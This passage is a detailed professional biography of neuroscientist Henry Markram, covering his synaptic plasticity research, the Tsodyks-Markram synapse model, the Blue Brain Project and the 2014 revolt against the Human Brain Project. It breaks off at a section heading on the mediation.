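# Henry Markram: a professional biography

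## Who is Henry Markram, and how did he come to brain research?

Henry Markram (born 28 March 1962) is a South African-born Israeli neuroscientist and a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). His scientific reputation rests on recordings he made in the 1990s from pairs of connected brain cells. The best-known result is that a connection grows stronger or weaker depending on which cell fires first, an effect called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Outside the field he is better known for trying to simulate a brain on a supercomputer. He founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005 and later the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European Union research programme. *The Man Who Builds Brains*, a Discover magazine profile from the Blue Brain years, described him as that project's "leader and cheerleader". He also co-founded the scientific publisher Frontiers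 and the AI company inait.

Most of the dates up to 2005 in the table come from *Henry Markram*, a profile by the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation. The main sources for the later years are The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, in which the journalist Jennifer Schenker interviewed Markram around January 2026, and EPFL's *Publications*, his laboratory's list of papers.

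| Year | Post or event |
|---|---|
| 1962 | Born in the Kalahari, South Africa |
| 1980 | Finishes school at Kearsney College |
| 1988 | Ends his studies in medicine and neuroscience at the University of Cape Town; moves to Israel |
| 1991 | PhD, Weizmann Institute of Science, Rehovot |
| 1992 | Fulbright Scholar, US National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| 1994 | Minerva Fellow, Max Planck Institute for Medical Research, Heidelberg |
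| 1995 | Starts his own laboratory at the Weizmann Institute |
| 2000 | Sabbatical year, University of California, San Francisco |
| 2002 | Full professor at EPFL; founds the Brain Mind Institute there |
| 2005 | Founds the Blue Brain Project, which runs until the end of 2024 |
| 2007 | Co-founds Frontiers |
| 2013 | The Human Brain Project begins, with Markram leading it |
| 2018 | inait, which he co-founded, is at work by this year |
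| 2025 | Launches the Open Brain Institute with his wife, the neuroscientist Kamila Markram |
| 2026 | Professor at EPFL, still publishing with his laboratory |

### Neurons, synapses and the patch clamp

A neuron is a cell that keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. When it rises past a threshold, the cell fires an action potential, or spike. This electrical pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along the cell's output fibre, which ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell. Channels in that cell's membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and its voltage shifts slightly. Such an upward shift is called an excitatory postsynaptic potential, and a cell usually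 needs many of them close together to fire.

Markram spent much of his laboratory career studying the conditions under which synapses change strength with use, which is called synaptic plasticity. After a burst of activity, the same incoming spike may cause a larger or smaller response in the receiving neuron than before, and the difference can last for hours or longer. Most neuroscientists regard synaptic plasticity as a large part of the physical basis of learning and memory.

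He did that work mainly with the patch clamp. A researcher presses the tip of a fine glass pipette against a cell until the glass seals to the membrane, and a sensitive amplifier then measures the cell's currents or voltage. The method's inventors, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann, won the Nobel Prize in 1991 for their work, and Sakmann later became Markram's host in Heidelberg. UCT News' *Equipment helps researchers listen in on brain's communication* (2013) describes a set of patch-clamp equipment that Markram had given to the University of Cape Town. An artificial fluid keeps a slice of brain tissue alive under a microscope while robotic arms lower the glass electrodes onto single cells. The apparatus floats on a cushion of air because the slightest vibration would spoil the recording. This set could reach four cells at once. With several pipettes in place, a researcher can make one neuron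 fire and measure what happens in its neighbours, and Markram later became known for experiments of this kind.

### Cape Town

Markram attended Kearsney College, a boys' boarding school near Durban. According to GESDA, he finished school in 1980, though 1979 is also given as the year he matriculated. He then went to the University of Cape Town, where he "started a dual scientific and medical career", according to his official EPFL biography, *Henry Markram*. In science, he studied physiology and the history and philosophy of science.

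Markram's first research was on the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Working with living animals, he recorded the activity of neurons in the pontomedullary reticular formation, a loosely organised network of cells that runs through the brainstem and helps to control arousal. A sensory neuron's receptive field is the range of stimuli that make it respond. According to EPFL, Markram found that these neurons had polymodal fields, meaning that a single cell responded to more than one kind of sensation. He also found that acetylcholine reorganised the fields. Acetylcholine is a neurotransmitter that, in much of the brain, acts chiefly as a modulator, altering how strongly cells respond to other signals. It also became the subject of his doctorate.

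Two Cape Town scientists, Lauriston Kellaway and Rodney Douglas, jointly supervised Markram's honours degree in the mid-1980s. UCT News credits his honours work with sparking his interest in neuroscience and launching his career. Douglas later moved to Zurich, where he co-founded the Institute of Neuroinformatics and became known for his work on the circuitry of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which Markram also began studying in the 1990s. Markram later donated equipment worth 1.5 million rand to Kellaway's laboratory, fulfilling a promise he had made to Kellaway.

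Markram told The Innovator that he had wanted to go into psychiatry, but came to think that nobody could really treat a patient without fully understanding the brain, and that fully understanding it required being able to build one. He said this happened "40 years ago", while he was still in South Africa, which would make it about 1986.

The part about psychiatry is plausible and fits with his medical studies. The part about building a brain is harder to date. In an earlier interview, ISRAEL21c's *Building an electronic human brain*, given after Blue Brain had finished its first model in late 2006, Markram said he had realised "already in the early 1990s" that understanding the brain would take a working computer model. Even in The Innovator's interview, the plan to build a brain appears first as a student's insight and then as a conclusion he reached after years of mapping, once he saw that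 no map could be complete because brains differ by species, age and disease. His doctoral research involved neither maps nor models. He probably left Cape Town wanting to understand the brain and decided to model it later.

### The move to Israel, and what he had finished before it

Markram left South Africa on a fellowship from the Karyn Kupcinet programme, which brings science students from abroad to work in the laboratories of the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, south of Tel Aviv. He told ISRAEL21c that he was so excited by what the institute had to offer that he stopped his studies in South Africa and moved to Israel. He moved in 1988 and served in the Israeli army in 1990, in the middle of his doctorate.

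It is unclear which studies Markram stopped, and the sources give three different dates for his time at Cape Town. UCT News, the university's own outlet, calls him a BSc honours graduate of 1985. The Université de Lausanne's *Markram, Henry* (2023), an entry in a database of Swiss elites, lists a 1986 BSc from Cape Town under medicine. GESDA writes that he studied medicine and neuroscience there and gives the date 1988, but names no degree.

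These dates conflict less than they seem to. A student who completes a degree at the end of one year may formally receive it the next, which would explain the two dates of 1985 and 1986. GESDA's years appear to mark the end of each stage of his career, and he left the country in 1988. If so, he earned a science degree in the mid-1980s, continued studying medicine, and then broke off his medical studies to go to Israel. This is an inference, but it agrees with what he told ISRAEL21c.

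No source shows that Markram completed a medical degree. The Lausanne entry goes straight from his BSc to his 1991 doctorate. EPFL's biography, which covers his achievements in detail, says he started a medical career but mentions no medical qualification. One text does call him a doctor, a biography of Markram and his son by the German journalist Lorenz Wagner, published in English as *The Boy Who Felt Too Much*. The sample of the German original at Onleihe (2020), a library lending service, contains the sentence "Henry war Arzt" ("Henry was a doctor"). Wagner adds that Markram had worked with babies in hospitals, and describes physicians on a maternity ward addressing him as a colleague.

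That is weak evidence for a degree. Medical students also work on hospital wards, and Wagner is telling a family's story with little concern for exact dates. A few paragraphs later, he writes that Markram was "just 35" when he returned to the Weizmann Institute to set up his laboratory, which would have been in 1997. But GESDA dates the laboratory to 1995, and Markram told ISRAEL21c that he started work there that year, when he would have been 32 or 33. Unless a record from Cape Town turns up, it is safer to say that he trained in medicine but did not finish.

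### The doctorate: acetylcholine and the NMDA receptor

Markram's supervisor at the Weizmann Institute was the neurobiologist Menahem Segal. Segal had earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1972 and had worked at Weizmann since 1975, according to the CV in Academia Europaea's *Menahem Segal*. Under Segal, Markram switched from studying the brainstem to studying the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming new memories.

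Researchers already had good reason to link acetylcholine with memory. *Neuromodulation of hippocampal long-term synaptic plasticity*, a 2019 review, summarises the evidence that memory suffers when acetylcholine runs low in the brain or a drug blocks its receptors. The hippocampus gets its acetylcholine through fibres from the medial septum and diagonal band, a small region at the base of the forebrain. These fibres release it when an animal is aroused or meets a reward. But researchers did not yet have a mechanism for the link at the level of the single cell.

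Markram and Segal looked for one in the NMDA receptor, one of several receptors that respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. (Its name comes from N-methyl-D-aspartate, an artificial compound that activates this type but not the others.) At a neuron's resting voltage, a magnesium ion plugs the receptor's channel, so glutamate alone has little effect. The magnesium leaves and the channel conducts only if other inputs have already raised the cell's voltage. The channel therefore opens when a signal from the sending cell coincides with activity in the receiving one. Calcium then enters, and at many synapses it sets off the chemical changes that strengthen the connection. Anything that amplifies the NMDA receptor's response should make such strengthening easier.

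Markram and Segal (1990), in *Acetylcholine potentiates responses to N-methyl-D-aspartate in the rat hippocampus*, tested whether acetylcholine strengthens neurons' response to the drug NMDA. They kept slices of rat hippocampus alive and recorded from inside single neurons of CA1, one of its main areas. They used an electric current to drive small doses of NMDA out of a pipette onto the cell, and compared its response with and without acetylcholine. The response was larger with acetylcholine. Atropine, a drug that blocks the muscarinic family of acetylcholine receptors, abolished the increase, so the effect depended on those receptors.

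Markram and Segal also tested whether acetylcholine boosted the NMDA response only by raising the cell's voltage. Acetylcholine excites these neurons by reducing the outflow of potassium, which raises their voltage. A higher voltage would dislodge more magnesium and increase the NMDA response even if acetylcholine did nothing to the receptor. The researchers therefore recorded under voltage clamp, in which the amplifier holds the cell's voltage at a fixed value and measures the current needed to keep it there. They found that the boost did not depend on the changes in voltage or potassium flow that acetylcholine caused.

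A second 1990 paper from the same laboratory, *Long-lasting facilitation of excitatory postsynaptic potentials in the rat hippocampus by acetylcholine*, examined working synapses instead of responses to an artificial compound. The experimenters stimulated the natural fibres that run into CA1 and measured the resulting excitatory potentials. Acetylcholine weakened these potentials briefly, then strengthened them for a long time. Atropine blocked both phases. The strengthening also appeared in cells filled with caesium, which plugs potassium channels, so potassium again could not explain it. The most telling result was that the early weakening reduced every part of the potential, while the later strengthening enlarged only the slow part, to which NMDA receptors contribute.

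In his 1991 thesis, *Acetylcholine interacts with the NMDA receptor through the phosphoinositide pathway*, Markram proposed that acetylcholine affects the NMDA receptor indirectly, through messengers inside the cell. In this pathway, a receptor on the cell's surface causes enzymes to split certain fats in the membrane, and the fragments act as the messengers.

In its biography of Markram, EPFL credits him with being the first to show in vitro (in tissue outside the body) that acetylcholine modulates the NMDA receptor. EPFL adds that acetylcholine "thereby gates which synapses can undergo synaptic plasticity". The recordings support the modulation well. The gating is a reasonable inference, since plasticity at these synapses commonly depends on the receptor, but it is an interpretation of what the larger responses are for. During the same years, Markram also described the electrical properties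 and shapes of the acetylcholine-producing cells in the medial septum and diagonal band, which supply the hippocampus with acetylcholine. EPFL says he was the first to do this as well.

Later work has supported the basic effect but complicated the explanation of how it happens. Bali, Nagy and Hernádi (2017), in *Alpha7 Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptors Play a Predominant Role in the Cholinergic Potentiation*, applied both substances to CA1 in living, anaesthetised rats and counted spikes. Each substance raised the firing rate, and the two together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, they attributed most of the boost to a nicotinic receptor, a member of the other main family, which atropine largely does not block at ordinary doses. Both results can be right, because a slice differs from a whole brain in many ways and firing rate depends on much more than the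 current through one type of receptor.

A third route runs outside neurons, through astrocytes, the star-shaped support cells that surround synapses. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, a November 2025 review, describes how acetylcholine acts on astrocytes, which respond by releasing D-serine, a molecule that the NMDA receptor needs alongside glutamate before it will open.

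## What did he discover in Heidelberg and at the Weizmann Institute?

After his doctorate, Markram held two fellowships abroad. In the first, as a Fulbright Scholar at the NIH, he studied synaptic vesicles, the tiny membrane sacs that store a neuron's neurotransmitter. When the neuron spikes, some of them release it into the synapse. According to EPFL, he isolated vesicles from tissue and used the patch clamp to characterise their ion channels. This work contributed little to his reputation, but vesicle release later became central to the models he helped build in Israel.

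The second was a Minerva fellowship, part of a German programme of scientific exchange with Israel. It brought him to Bert Sakmann's department at the Max Planck Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg, where researchers were discussing dendrites, the branched fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. For decades neuroscientists had paid little attention to whether a spike might travel backwards as well as out along the output fibre. In 1994 Greg Stuart and Sakmann placed one pipette on a neuron's cell body and another on its dendrite, and showed that the spike also travels actively into the dendrites.

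Markram measured the calcium that enters when this happens. A single synaptic potential, too small to make the cell fire, let in a little. A single returning spike caused a much larger rise in calcium that lasted about 100 milliseconds, according to *A history of spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (2011), a review that Markram co-wrote. Since calcium can trigger synaptic change, the finding raised the question of whether a synapse changes strength if it is active just before or just after this rise begins.

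### The 1997 experiment

Researchers could not answer this with the usual method of studying plasticity, which was to give an electric shock to a bundle of input fibres. A shock excites an unknown number of fibres, perhaps including some that release acetylcholine or other modulators, and the experimenter does not know exactly when each cell fires. Markram instead recorded from two connected neurons at once and controlled the spikes of both. He published the result in Science in 1997 with Joachim Lübke, Michael Frotscher and Sakmann.

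The cells were pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the neocortex, from layer 5, one of its deeper layers. *Information Processing with Frequency-Dependent Synaptic Connections* (Markram, Gupta and colleagues, 1998) describes the group's slices, which were 0.3 millimetres thick, came from the touch area of the cortex of rats about two weeks old, and were kept a little above 30°C. To find a connected pair, the experimenter makes one cell fire and looks for a small excitatory potential in a neighbour. The potential's average size gives a baseline.

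The experimenters then paired the firing of the two neurons, as Senn, Markram and Tsodyks (2000) describe in *An Algorithm for Modifying Neurotransmitter Release Probability*. Each neuron fired five spikes at 10 per second, and this was repeated ten times, once every four seconds. The experimenters made the receiving cell fire by injecting current, so they could choose the delay between the two cells' spikes. In one set of experiments the sending cell fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and in the other it fired 10 milliseconds after. They then tracked the size of the potential for about an hour.

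The connection grew stronger when the sending cell fired first and weaker when it fired second. The connection did not change when 100 milliseconds separated the last spike of one cell from the first spike of the other. Both orders used the same number of spikes at the same rate, so a rule based only on how much the two cells fire could not explain the difference.

The changes were fairly small and peaked 10 to 20 minutes after the pairing. In the simulation that Senn and his co-authors fitted to these recordings, the strengthening is at most about 20% and the weakening about 10%. Two further tests linked the strengthening to the mechanism Markram had been pursuing since his doctorate. It disappeared when the experimenters stopped the receiving cell from firing, and also when they blocked its NMDA receptors.

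The strengthening also depended on the rate of firing. The experimenters varied the rate from 2 to 40 spikes per second, with the receiving cell firing 2 milliseconds after the sending cell. Strengthening began at around 10 spikes per second, rose steeply and levelled off at higher rates. In another test at 20 spikes per second, lengthening each burst from 2 spikes to as many as 20 did not increase the effect. That test used only four to six pairs of cells per condition, and the results varied widely.

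Senn and colleagues also proposed how a synapse could register which cell fired first. If the sending cell fires first, glutamate is already on the NMDA receptors when the receiving cell's spike travels back through the dendrite. The receptors open and let in calcium, and a messenger travels back to the sending side and raises the probability that a vesicle will release its contents. If the spike arrives before the glutamate, calcium enters through other channels and alters the NMDA receptors, so that the glutamate then sets off a second messenger with the opposite effect. The scheme reproduced the recordings, but Senn and colleagues had tuned its parameters to them, so it is better read as a working hypothesis than as an established mechanism.

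*The Spike-Timing Dependence of Plasticity* (Feldman, 2012), an independent account, reports that researchers had by then seen some form of spike-timing dependence at more than 20 types of synapse, from insects to mammals. But at some synapses the effect of order is reversed, and at others every effective timing weakens the connection. Even at connections like the ones Markram studied, order decides the outcome only at moderate rates, roughly 10 to 20 spikes per second. Above about 30, the connection strengthens whatever the order, and below 10, pairing can weaken it even when the sending cell fires first. Feldman therefore treats timing as one of several factors, along with firing rate and the voltage in the dendrite, and notes that the 1997 paper had already recognised this.

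### Who found it first?

Several groups have a claim to part of this discovery. The most detailed account of their work, the 2011 history, is hardly neutral, because Markram wrote it with Wulfram Gerstner, another claimant. But it gives predecessors generous credit, and Feldman's shorter account agrees with it on the main points.

The idea that order matters was well over a decade old. In 1983 William Levy and Oswald Steward stimulated two pathways into the hippocampus, one weak and one strong. The weak pathway gained strength if its train of shocks came before the strong one and lost strength if it came after. This is the same asymmetry, but they tested trains of shocks to bundles of fibres, not the timing of single spikes. Dominique Debanne and colleagues came closer in 1994. They replaced the strong pathway with an artificial rise in the receiving cell's voltage and found that its timing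 relative to the input decided whether the synapse strengthened or weakened. But the rise lasted 250 milliseconds, far too long to reveal a rule that works on a scale of ten milliseconds.

Gerstner's claim rests on theoretical work. In 1993 he and his colleagues proposed that a synapse should strengthen when a spike in the receiving cell coincides with the incoming signal. They assumed that the spike travels back into the dendrites, which Stuart and Sakmann had not yet shown. Their 1996 paper, on how barn owls locate sounds so precisely, added that the synapse should weaken when the receiving cell fires before the signal arrives, and included a drawing of the full curve. According to the 2011 history, they drew it without knowing Markram's results. Markram had presented those results at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in 1995, but the full paper came out only in 1997.

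The 1997 paper reported results for a few delays. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo tested many more in cultured hippocampal neurons and mapped a window about 40 milliseconds wide in which strengthening flips to weakening within about a millisecond. Much of how neuroscientists now picture the effect comes from their work. Sen Song and colleagues introduced the name "spike-timing-dependent plasticity" in a 2000 paper.

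Markram and his Heidelberg co-authors have the best claim to the experimental discovery in its modern form, which is that the order of individual spikes, milliseconds apart, determines whether a connection between two identified neurons strengthens or weakens. Feldman credits their 1997 paper with this discovery. Markram does not have a good claim to the idea that order matters, the first prediction of the curve, or its detailed measurement.

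Markram was not the first person to record from connected pairs of neurons, although the press has sometimes said he was the first to patch two neurons at once. Roberto Malinow had recorded from four connected pairs of hippocampal neurons by 1991, and had strengthened their connections by making both cells fire together. Alex Thomson and colleagues published paired recordings from the neocortex in 1993. *A history of spike-timing-dependent plasticity* makes the narrower claim that Markram developed paired patch-clamp recording for connected pyramidal neurons in the neocortex. That is plausible, but Markram co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent evidence.

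### Redistribution of synaptic efficacy

When the Science paper appeared, Markram had been running his own laboratory at the Weizmann Institute for about two years. He had come back on a tenure-track post, and the institute promoted him in 1998. His main collaborator there was Misha Tsodyks, a theorist who had worked on mathematical models of memory. Together they asked what it means for a synapse to become "stronger".

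Most experimenters tested a synapse with one isolated spike, but real neurons fire in trains. At the connections between layer-5 pyramidal cells, each response in a train is usually smaller than the one before, an effect called synaptic depression. Physiologists had known about such effects since the 1940s. In *Redistribution of synaptic efficacy between neocortical pyramidal neurons* (1996), Markram and Tsodyks paired the activity of two cells as before but then tested the connection with trains of spikes. The response had grown only when the input came at low frequencies. They concluded that pairing had redistributed the synapse's existing strength across the train rather than increasing it overall.

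Their model of a depressing synapse, published in 1997, makes this precise. The size of the response to a spike is

response = A · U · R

and the value of R for the next spike is

R(next) = 1 − (1 − R(1 − U)) · exp(−Δt/τ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the absolute efficacy, the largest response the connection could produce if every release site released its transmitter.
- U is the fraction of the available resources that each spike uses. If depression arises entirely in the sending cell, it corresponds to the probability of release.
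- R is the fraction of resources available when a spike arrives. After a long rest it is 1.
- Δt is the time between two spikes.
- τ (tau) is the time constant of recovery, the time in which the missing resources shrink to about 37% of what they were.

A spike uses up a share U of the resources R, which leaves R(1 − U). The missing part is 1 − R(1 − U), and it shrinks exponentially until the next spike. The second equation subtracts from 1 the part that is still missing.

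Suppose pairing doubles U from 0.25 to 0.5. Let τ be 800 milliseconds, the approximate recovery time that Senn and colleagues use, and let the sending cell fire every 50 milliseconds. The responses, as fractions of A, are then as follows.

| Spike in the train | U = 0.25 | U = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2nd | 0.191 | 0.265 |
| 3rd | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 4th | 0.121 | 0.103 |
| 5th | 0.100 | 0.079 |
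| 10th | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| Steady level | 0.051 | 0.057 |

The first response doubles, but the steady response rises by only about 11%. From the fourth spike to the tenth, the "strengthened" synapse is the weaker of the two because it has used its resources early. If pairing had doubled A instead, every number in the column would have doubled.

The steady level barely moves because a synapse driven this fast can release only what it has recovered since the last spike, and recovery depends on τ. Above a limiting rate, which Markram and colleagues put at 5 to 30 spikes per second for depressing synapses, doubling the firing rate roughly halves each response. The average effect stays the same, so the receiving cell gets almost no information about how fast the sender is firing. It still responds to a sudden change in rate, because the first few spikes after the change reach a synapse that has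 not yet adjusted. Raising U lowers the limiting rate, so pairing changes which features of a spike train are transmitted. Markram and Tsodyks described this as a change in the content of the signal rather than its gain. They developed the argument in *The neural code between neocortical pyramidal neurons depends on neurotransmitter release probability* (1997). Larry Abbott, Sacha Nelson and colleagues reported similar findings that year with a different model.

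This also matters for the 1997 timing experiment, which measured the first response after a long silence, the one that a rise in U increases most. Senn and his co-authors report that the connections whose first response grew after pairing also depressed more during a train. So at these synapses, "stronger" and "weaker" are shorthand for a shift in efficacy towards the start of a train or away from it, and spike order probably determines which occurs.

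Later work has supported the observation but complicated the explanation. *Fully primed slowly recovering vesicles mediate presynaptic LTP at neocortical neurons* (2023) treats these layer-5 synapses as a prototypical case of lasting change on the sending side. It reports new recordings from layer-5 cells in rat slices, in which about half of the connections tested strengthened and depression at high frequencies increased, as Markram and Tsodyks had found. But recovery also became slower, so in the depressing-synapse model, pairing would have to change τ as well as U.

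The model has long remained in use, partly because it needs so few parameters. With one more time constant, it also covers facilitation, in which successive responses grow because U rises from spike to spike. *Computational models of neurotransmission at cerebellar synapses* lists its use in large simulations of the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of neurons, includes it as a built-in synapse type called *tsodyks_synapse*.

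### Inhibitory neurons, liquid computing and the data for a simulation

Markram's group next recorded from three or four neurons at a time. They found that a single pyramidal cell could form a depressing connection onto another pyramidal cell and a facilitating one onto an interneuron, a local and usually inhibitory cell. The same spikes thus had different effects on different neighbours. The type of connection depended on the types of both cells, while the exact values of A, U and τ varied from one connection to the next.

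In 2000, Anirudh Gupta, Yun Wang and Markram extended this to inhibitory connections, which use the neurotransmitter GABA. They sorted interneurons by shape and firing pattern, distinguished three types of inhibitory synapse, and proposed rules for which type an interneuron forms on a given target. Markram spent a sabbatical in San Francisco that year and left for Lausanne in 2002.

The mix of fast and slow processes in these circuits also led to a theory of computation. In 2002, Markram, Wolfgang Maass and Thomas Natschläger, the latter two of Graz University of Technology, published a model called the liquid state machine. An input disturbs a network of interconnected neurons much as a stone disturbs a pond, and the ripples briefly hold a trace of what the input was and when it arrived. A simple readout learns to extract the answer from this activity, while the network itself needs no training.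 Varied neurons and synapses help because they make different inputs leave more distinct traces. Herbert Jaeger had independently proposed a similar model, the echo state network, in 2001, and researchers now group the two as reservoir computing.

The recordings mattered at least as much to Markram's later career as the theory did. A pipette that measures a cell's voltage can also fill the cell with biocytin, a tracer that makes its whole shape visible under a microscope. One experiment could therefore yield the shapes and firing patterns of several cells, which cells connected to which, the number and location of contacts in each connection, and the values of A, U and τ. A detailed simulation of cortical tissue needs these data. EPFL, writing with hindsight, describes the Heidelberg recordings as the first step in a systematic "reverse engineering" of the neocortex. It says that Markram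 used the resulting databases to launch Blue Brain in 2005.

The data also had limits that would affect any simulation built on them. The slices described in 1998 came from one area of the cortex in very young rats. Cutting a slice severs many of a neuron's connections and removes the natural supply of modulators such as acetylcholine, whose effect on synapses Markram had studied for his doctorate.

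## What did he lead at EPFL, and why did his leadership of the Human Brain Project end?

Markram moved to EPFL as a full professor in 2002, and founded and directed the Brain Mind Institute there. Patrick Aebischer, who had degrees in medicine and neuroscience, was EPFL's president from March 2000 to the end of 2016. GESDA credits him with making EPFL a world-class science university. During his presidency, EPFL hired Markram, Blue Brain began, and EPFL won its bid to run the Human Brain Project. Markram could hardly have based projects of that size in Lausanne without Aebischer's support.

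Pierre Magistretti, who studies how the brain uses energy, joined Markram as co-director of the institute in 2005, the year Blue Brain began, and became director in 2008. Meanwhile, Markram's laboratory built equipment for recording from many neurons at once. The laboratory found that connections between neurons appear and disappear, and that they do so faster when the tissue is excited. EPFL calls this the first demonstration that circuits constantly rewire themselves.

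The laboratory also studied a rat model of autism, using rats whose mothers had received valproate, an epilepsy drug that raises the risk of autism in children exposed to it in the womb. Markram's group found that the young rats' neocortical neurons were unusually densely connected and easily excited, and that their synapses changed strength more readily, which it attributed to an excess of NMDA receptors. The amygdala, a region involved in fear, showed similar changes, and the rats were abnormally fearful. Henry and Kamila Markram used these findings to develop the "intense world" theory that an autistic brain reacts and learns too strongly, making the world painfully intense. EPFL, Markram's own institution, gives a favourable account in its biography of him, saying that the theory is gaining rapid recognition and that other laboratories have extended the findings to more brain regions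 and animal models. The theory remains a hypothesis. It fits the over-sensitivity to sound or touch that many autistic people describe, but fits less well with the under-sensitivity that others have, and drug-exposed rats are weak evidence about a human condition with many causes.

### How Blue Brain built a circuit

Markram launched Blue Brain in 2005 with the recordings he had begun collecting in Heidelberg and at the Weizmann Institute, and with a Blue Gene supercomputer from IBM. Its first object was a small block of neocortex called a column. No laboratory could measure every cell and connection in such a block, so the team measured samples, derived rules from them and had software fill in the rest. The result is called a digital reconstruction. The team built one in five steps:

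1. **Place the cells.** The software defines a volume of tissue and fills it with neurons at the densities measured in real brains. It assigns each neuron a type.
2. **Grow the branches.** Each neuron needs dendrites and an axon, its output fibre. The early models used shapes traced from real cells. Later software grew new shapes that followed the statistics of each type.
3. **Form the synapses.** Wherever one cell's axon passes very close to another's dendrite, a synapse is possible. This gives far too many candidates, so the software removes most of them until the numbers agree with measurements.
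4. **Model the electrical behaviour.** The software divides each neuron into short segments and calculates the voltage in each from the currents through its ion channels. The team adjusts the channels until the model cell fires like a recorded one. The synapses follow equations like those Markram and Tsodyks had developed.
5. **Compare with experiment.** The team runs the circuit on a supercomputer and checks it against measurements that it did not use in the construction. A mismatch points to a wrong rule or missing data.

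The fifth step is the most important scientifically, because a model with so many adjustable parts can easily reproduce the data used to build it. EPFL's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* lists two main uses for the method: predicting biological data that nobody has measured, and running experiments that laboratories cannot yet do.

The neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent thought this put the work in the wrong order. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014), they argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and it tests a precise hypothesis. Biologists had no detailed map of the connections within and between brain areas, and Markram's simulations had no stated hypothesis to test. Other critics compared the approach to copying a computer's hardware atom by atom in the hope of understanding its software.

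The table shows that the models grew enormously over 20 years. Its last row gives the size of the brain Markram promised in 2009.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| First rat column, begun in 2005 | 10,000 | 30 million |
| Rat microcircuit in the journal Cell, October 2015 | about 31,000 | about 37 million |
| Total modelled by the close, December 2024 | 70 million | 88 billion |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion |

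The Cell paper was the first full, peer-reviewed account of the reconstruction, ten years after the project began. It covered about a third of a cubic millimetre of tissue. The final figures come from EPFL's *Press Resources*. A whole mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, about 1,000 times fewer than a human brain.

The Swiss federal government funded Blue Brain, and the ETH Board, which supervises the country's two federal institutes of technology, oversaw it. More than 350 people worked on the project. According to EPFL's *Blue Brain Project*, the team published its models, data and more than 18 million lines of code in around 300 papers. A non-profit successor, the Open Brain Institute, now gives researchers access to these resources.

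EPFL described the end of the project as "mission accomplished", meaning that the team had overcome most of the major obstacles to building models of mouse brains, and of parts of rat and human brains, semi-automatically. EPFL acknowledges that the models represent average mouse tissue rather than any particular brain, and that while most regions have detailed models, the less well-known ones have only simplified models. The claim is fair if the goal was a reference model of the mouse brain and the tools to improve it, but Markram had announced a much larger goal.

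### The ten-year promise and the European award

In July 2009 Markram gave a TED talk about simulating the human brain on a supercomputer. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, adding that he would then send a hologram to talk to them. He suggested that the model might be conscious. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a 2015 Scientific American investigation by the journalist Stefan Theil, lists other promises he made in talks and articles: drug discovery by simulation, fewer animal experiments, a better understanding of Alzheimer's disease, faster computers and possibly intelligent robots. Markram also had a personal motive. His son Kai is autistic, and he told The Guardian in 2013 that he wanted to experience the world from inside a simulation of his son's brain.

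In July 2010, the European Commission called for proposals in a competition for two "flagship" technology projects of about €1 billion each. Markram's team prepared its bid at EPFL, and more than 240 laboratories were initially expected to take part. Some scientists joined despite doubts about the project's promises. Two of them, Frégnac and Laurent, write that an opportunity on this scale seemed unlikely to come again, and that they trusted researchers to work out the details together.

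In January 2013 the Commission chose the Human Brain Project (HBP) and a project on graphene from six finalists. The HBP started that October, coordinated by EPFL. Its funding was less secure than the headline sum suggested, because the Commission intended to pay only about half. Researchers who wanted to join as partners had to raise most of the rest from national agencies and other funders before the HBP's management decided whether to accept them.

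### The revolt of 2014

Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier of Heidelberg University ran the project as a three-man executive committee. In spring 2014, only months after the project started, they planned its much larger second phase and cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making, from the core programme. The plan also dropped research on non-human primates and limited neuroscience mainly to brain atlases, simulations and processing existing data.

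Stanislas Dehaene, who led the cognitive work, withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. He told Nature that he was dismayed by the bureaucracy and the lack of "transparent democratic reviewing". All 18 principal investigators in his subproject, including Dehaene, left.

On 7 July, 154 scientists sent the Commission the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that many laboratories had refused to join from the beginning because the approach was too narrow, and that the new plan narrowed it further. They asked for an open and independent review. If that proved impossible, they wanted the money to fund individual investigators' neuroscience grants. They also pledged not to apply for the HBP's partnering projects, which was a serious threat because the project depended on such partners for about half its budget.

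The signatories included Rodney Douglas, who had supervised Markram's honours work in Cape Town, and several scientists at the Weizmann Institute. More than 800 people eventually signed. The protest was largely confined to neuroscience, however. In Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, Meier said that his computing section was happy and that biologists were perhaps less used to projects of this size than physicists were.

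Markram called the accusation of secrecy "entirely groundless" and said the critics were a minority of the project's participants. In BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, he described the criticism as "premature" and likened it to the early backlash against the Human Genome Project. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and faced mostly technical problems, neither of which was true of the HBP. Their argument was stronger, because researchers can tell when they have finished reading a genome, a sequence of known length, but nobody had defined what a completed simulation of a human brain would have to do.

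Markram made some concessions. He accepted his advisory boards' recommendation that the subproject leaders elect the project's chair and executive committee for terms of no more than three years, and that the chair not lead a subproject. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had helped to organise the letter, said this was not enough, because the HBP should represent neuroscientists at large as well as its own board. The Commission replied that it was confident its planned review would deal with the critics' concerns.

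### The mediation and the vote

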